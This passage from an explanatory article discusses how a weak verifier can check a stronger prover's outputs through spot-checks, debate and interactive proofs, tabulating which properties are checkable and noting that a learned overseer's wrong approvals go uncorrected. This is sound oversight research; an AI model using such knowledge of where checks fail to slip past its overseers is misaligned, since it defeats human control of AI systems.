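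Those bounds depend on the task. If a conference schedule has 1,000 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict with probability 1/1,000, so the reviewer would do better to check the whole list once.

Small checks can also be unexpectedly difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with language models in both roles. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The simulations do not estimate human error rates because no people took part.

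### Which global properties come within reach

Like certificates, these protocols work best on properties that are precisely defined and depend only on the output. When a check relies on human judgment, how well they work depends heavily on how many of those judgments would have to change to reverse the verdict.

| Claim about an output | What a weak verifier can do |
| --- | --- |
| No lemma depends on itself, given a complete list of citations | Question one prover, in time close to proportional to the length of the list |
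| The conclusion follows from the listed rules | Judge a debate, or check a short cryptographic proof |
| No shorter round trip exists | Question one prover, which may need exponential time |
| The lawyer would approve most passages, by a clear margin | Spot-check her judgments, with or without a prover |
| The lawyer would approve every passage | Rely on an honest opponent or on signed judgments for every passage |
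| No lemma depends on itself, when only an expert can tell which lemmas an argument uses | The same, because one unnoticed dependency can create a loop |
| This program will never delete the user's files, however long it runs | Nothing that works for every program |

A learned overseer could take the lawyer's place and judge one passage at a time, while an ordinary program runs the protocol. The protocol would then make up for the overseer's inability to combine its judgments, but not for mistakes in those judgments. If the overseer wrongly approves a passage, an honest debater gains nothing by leading the dispute to it.
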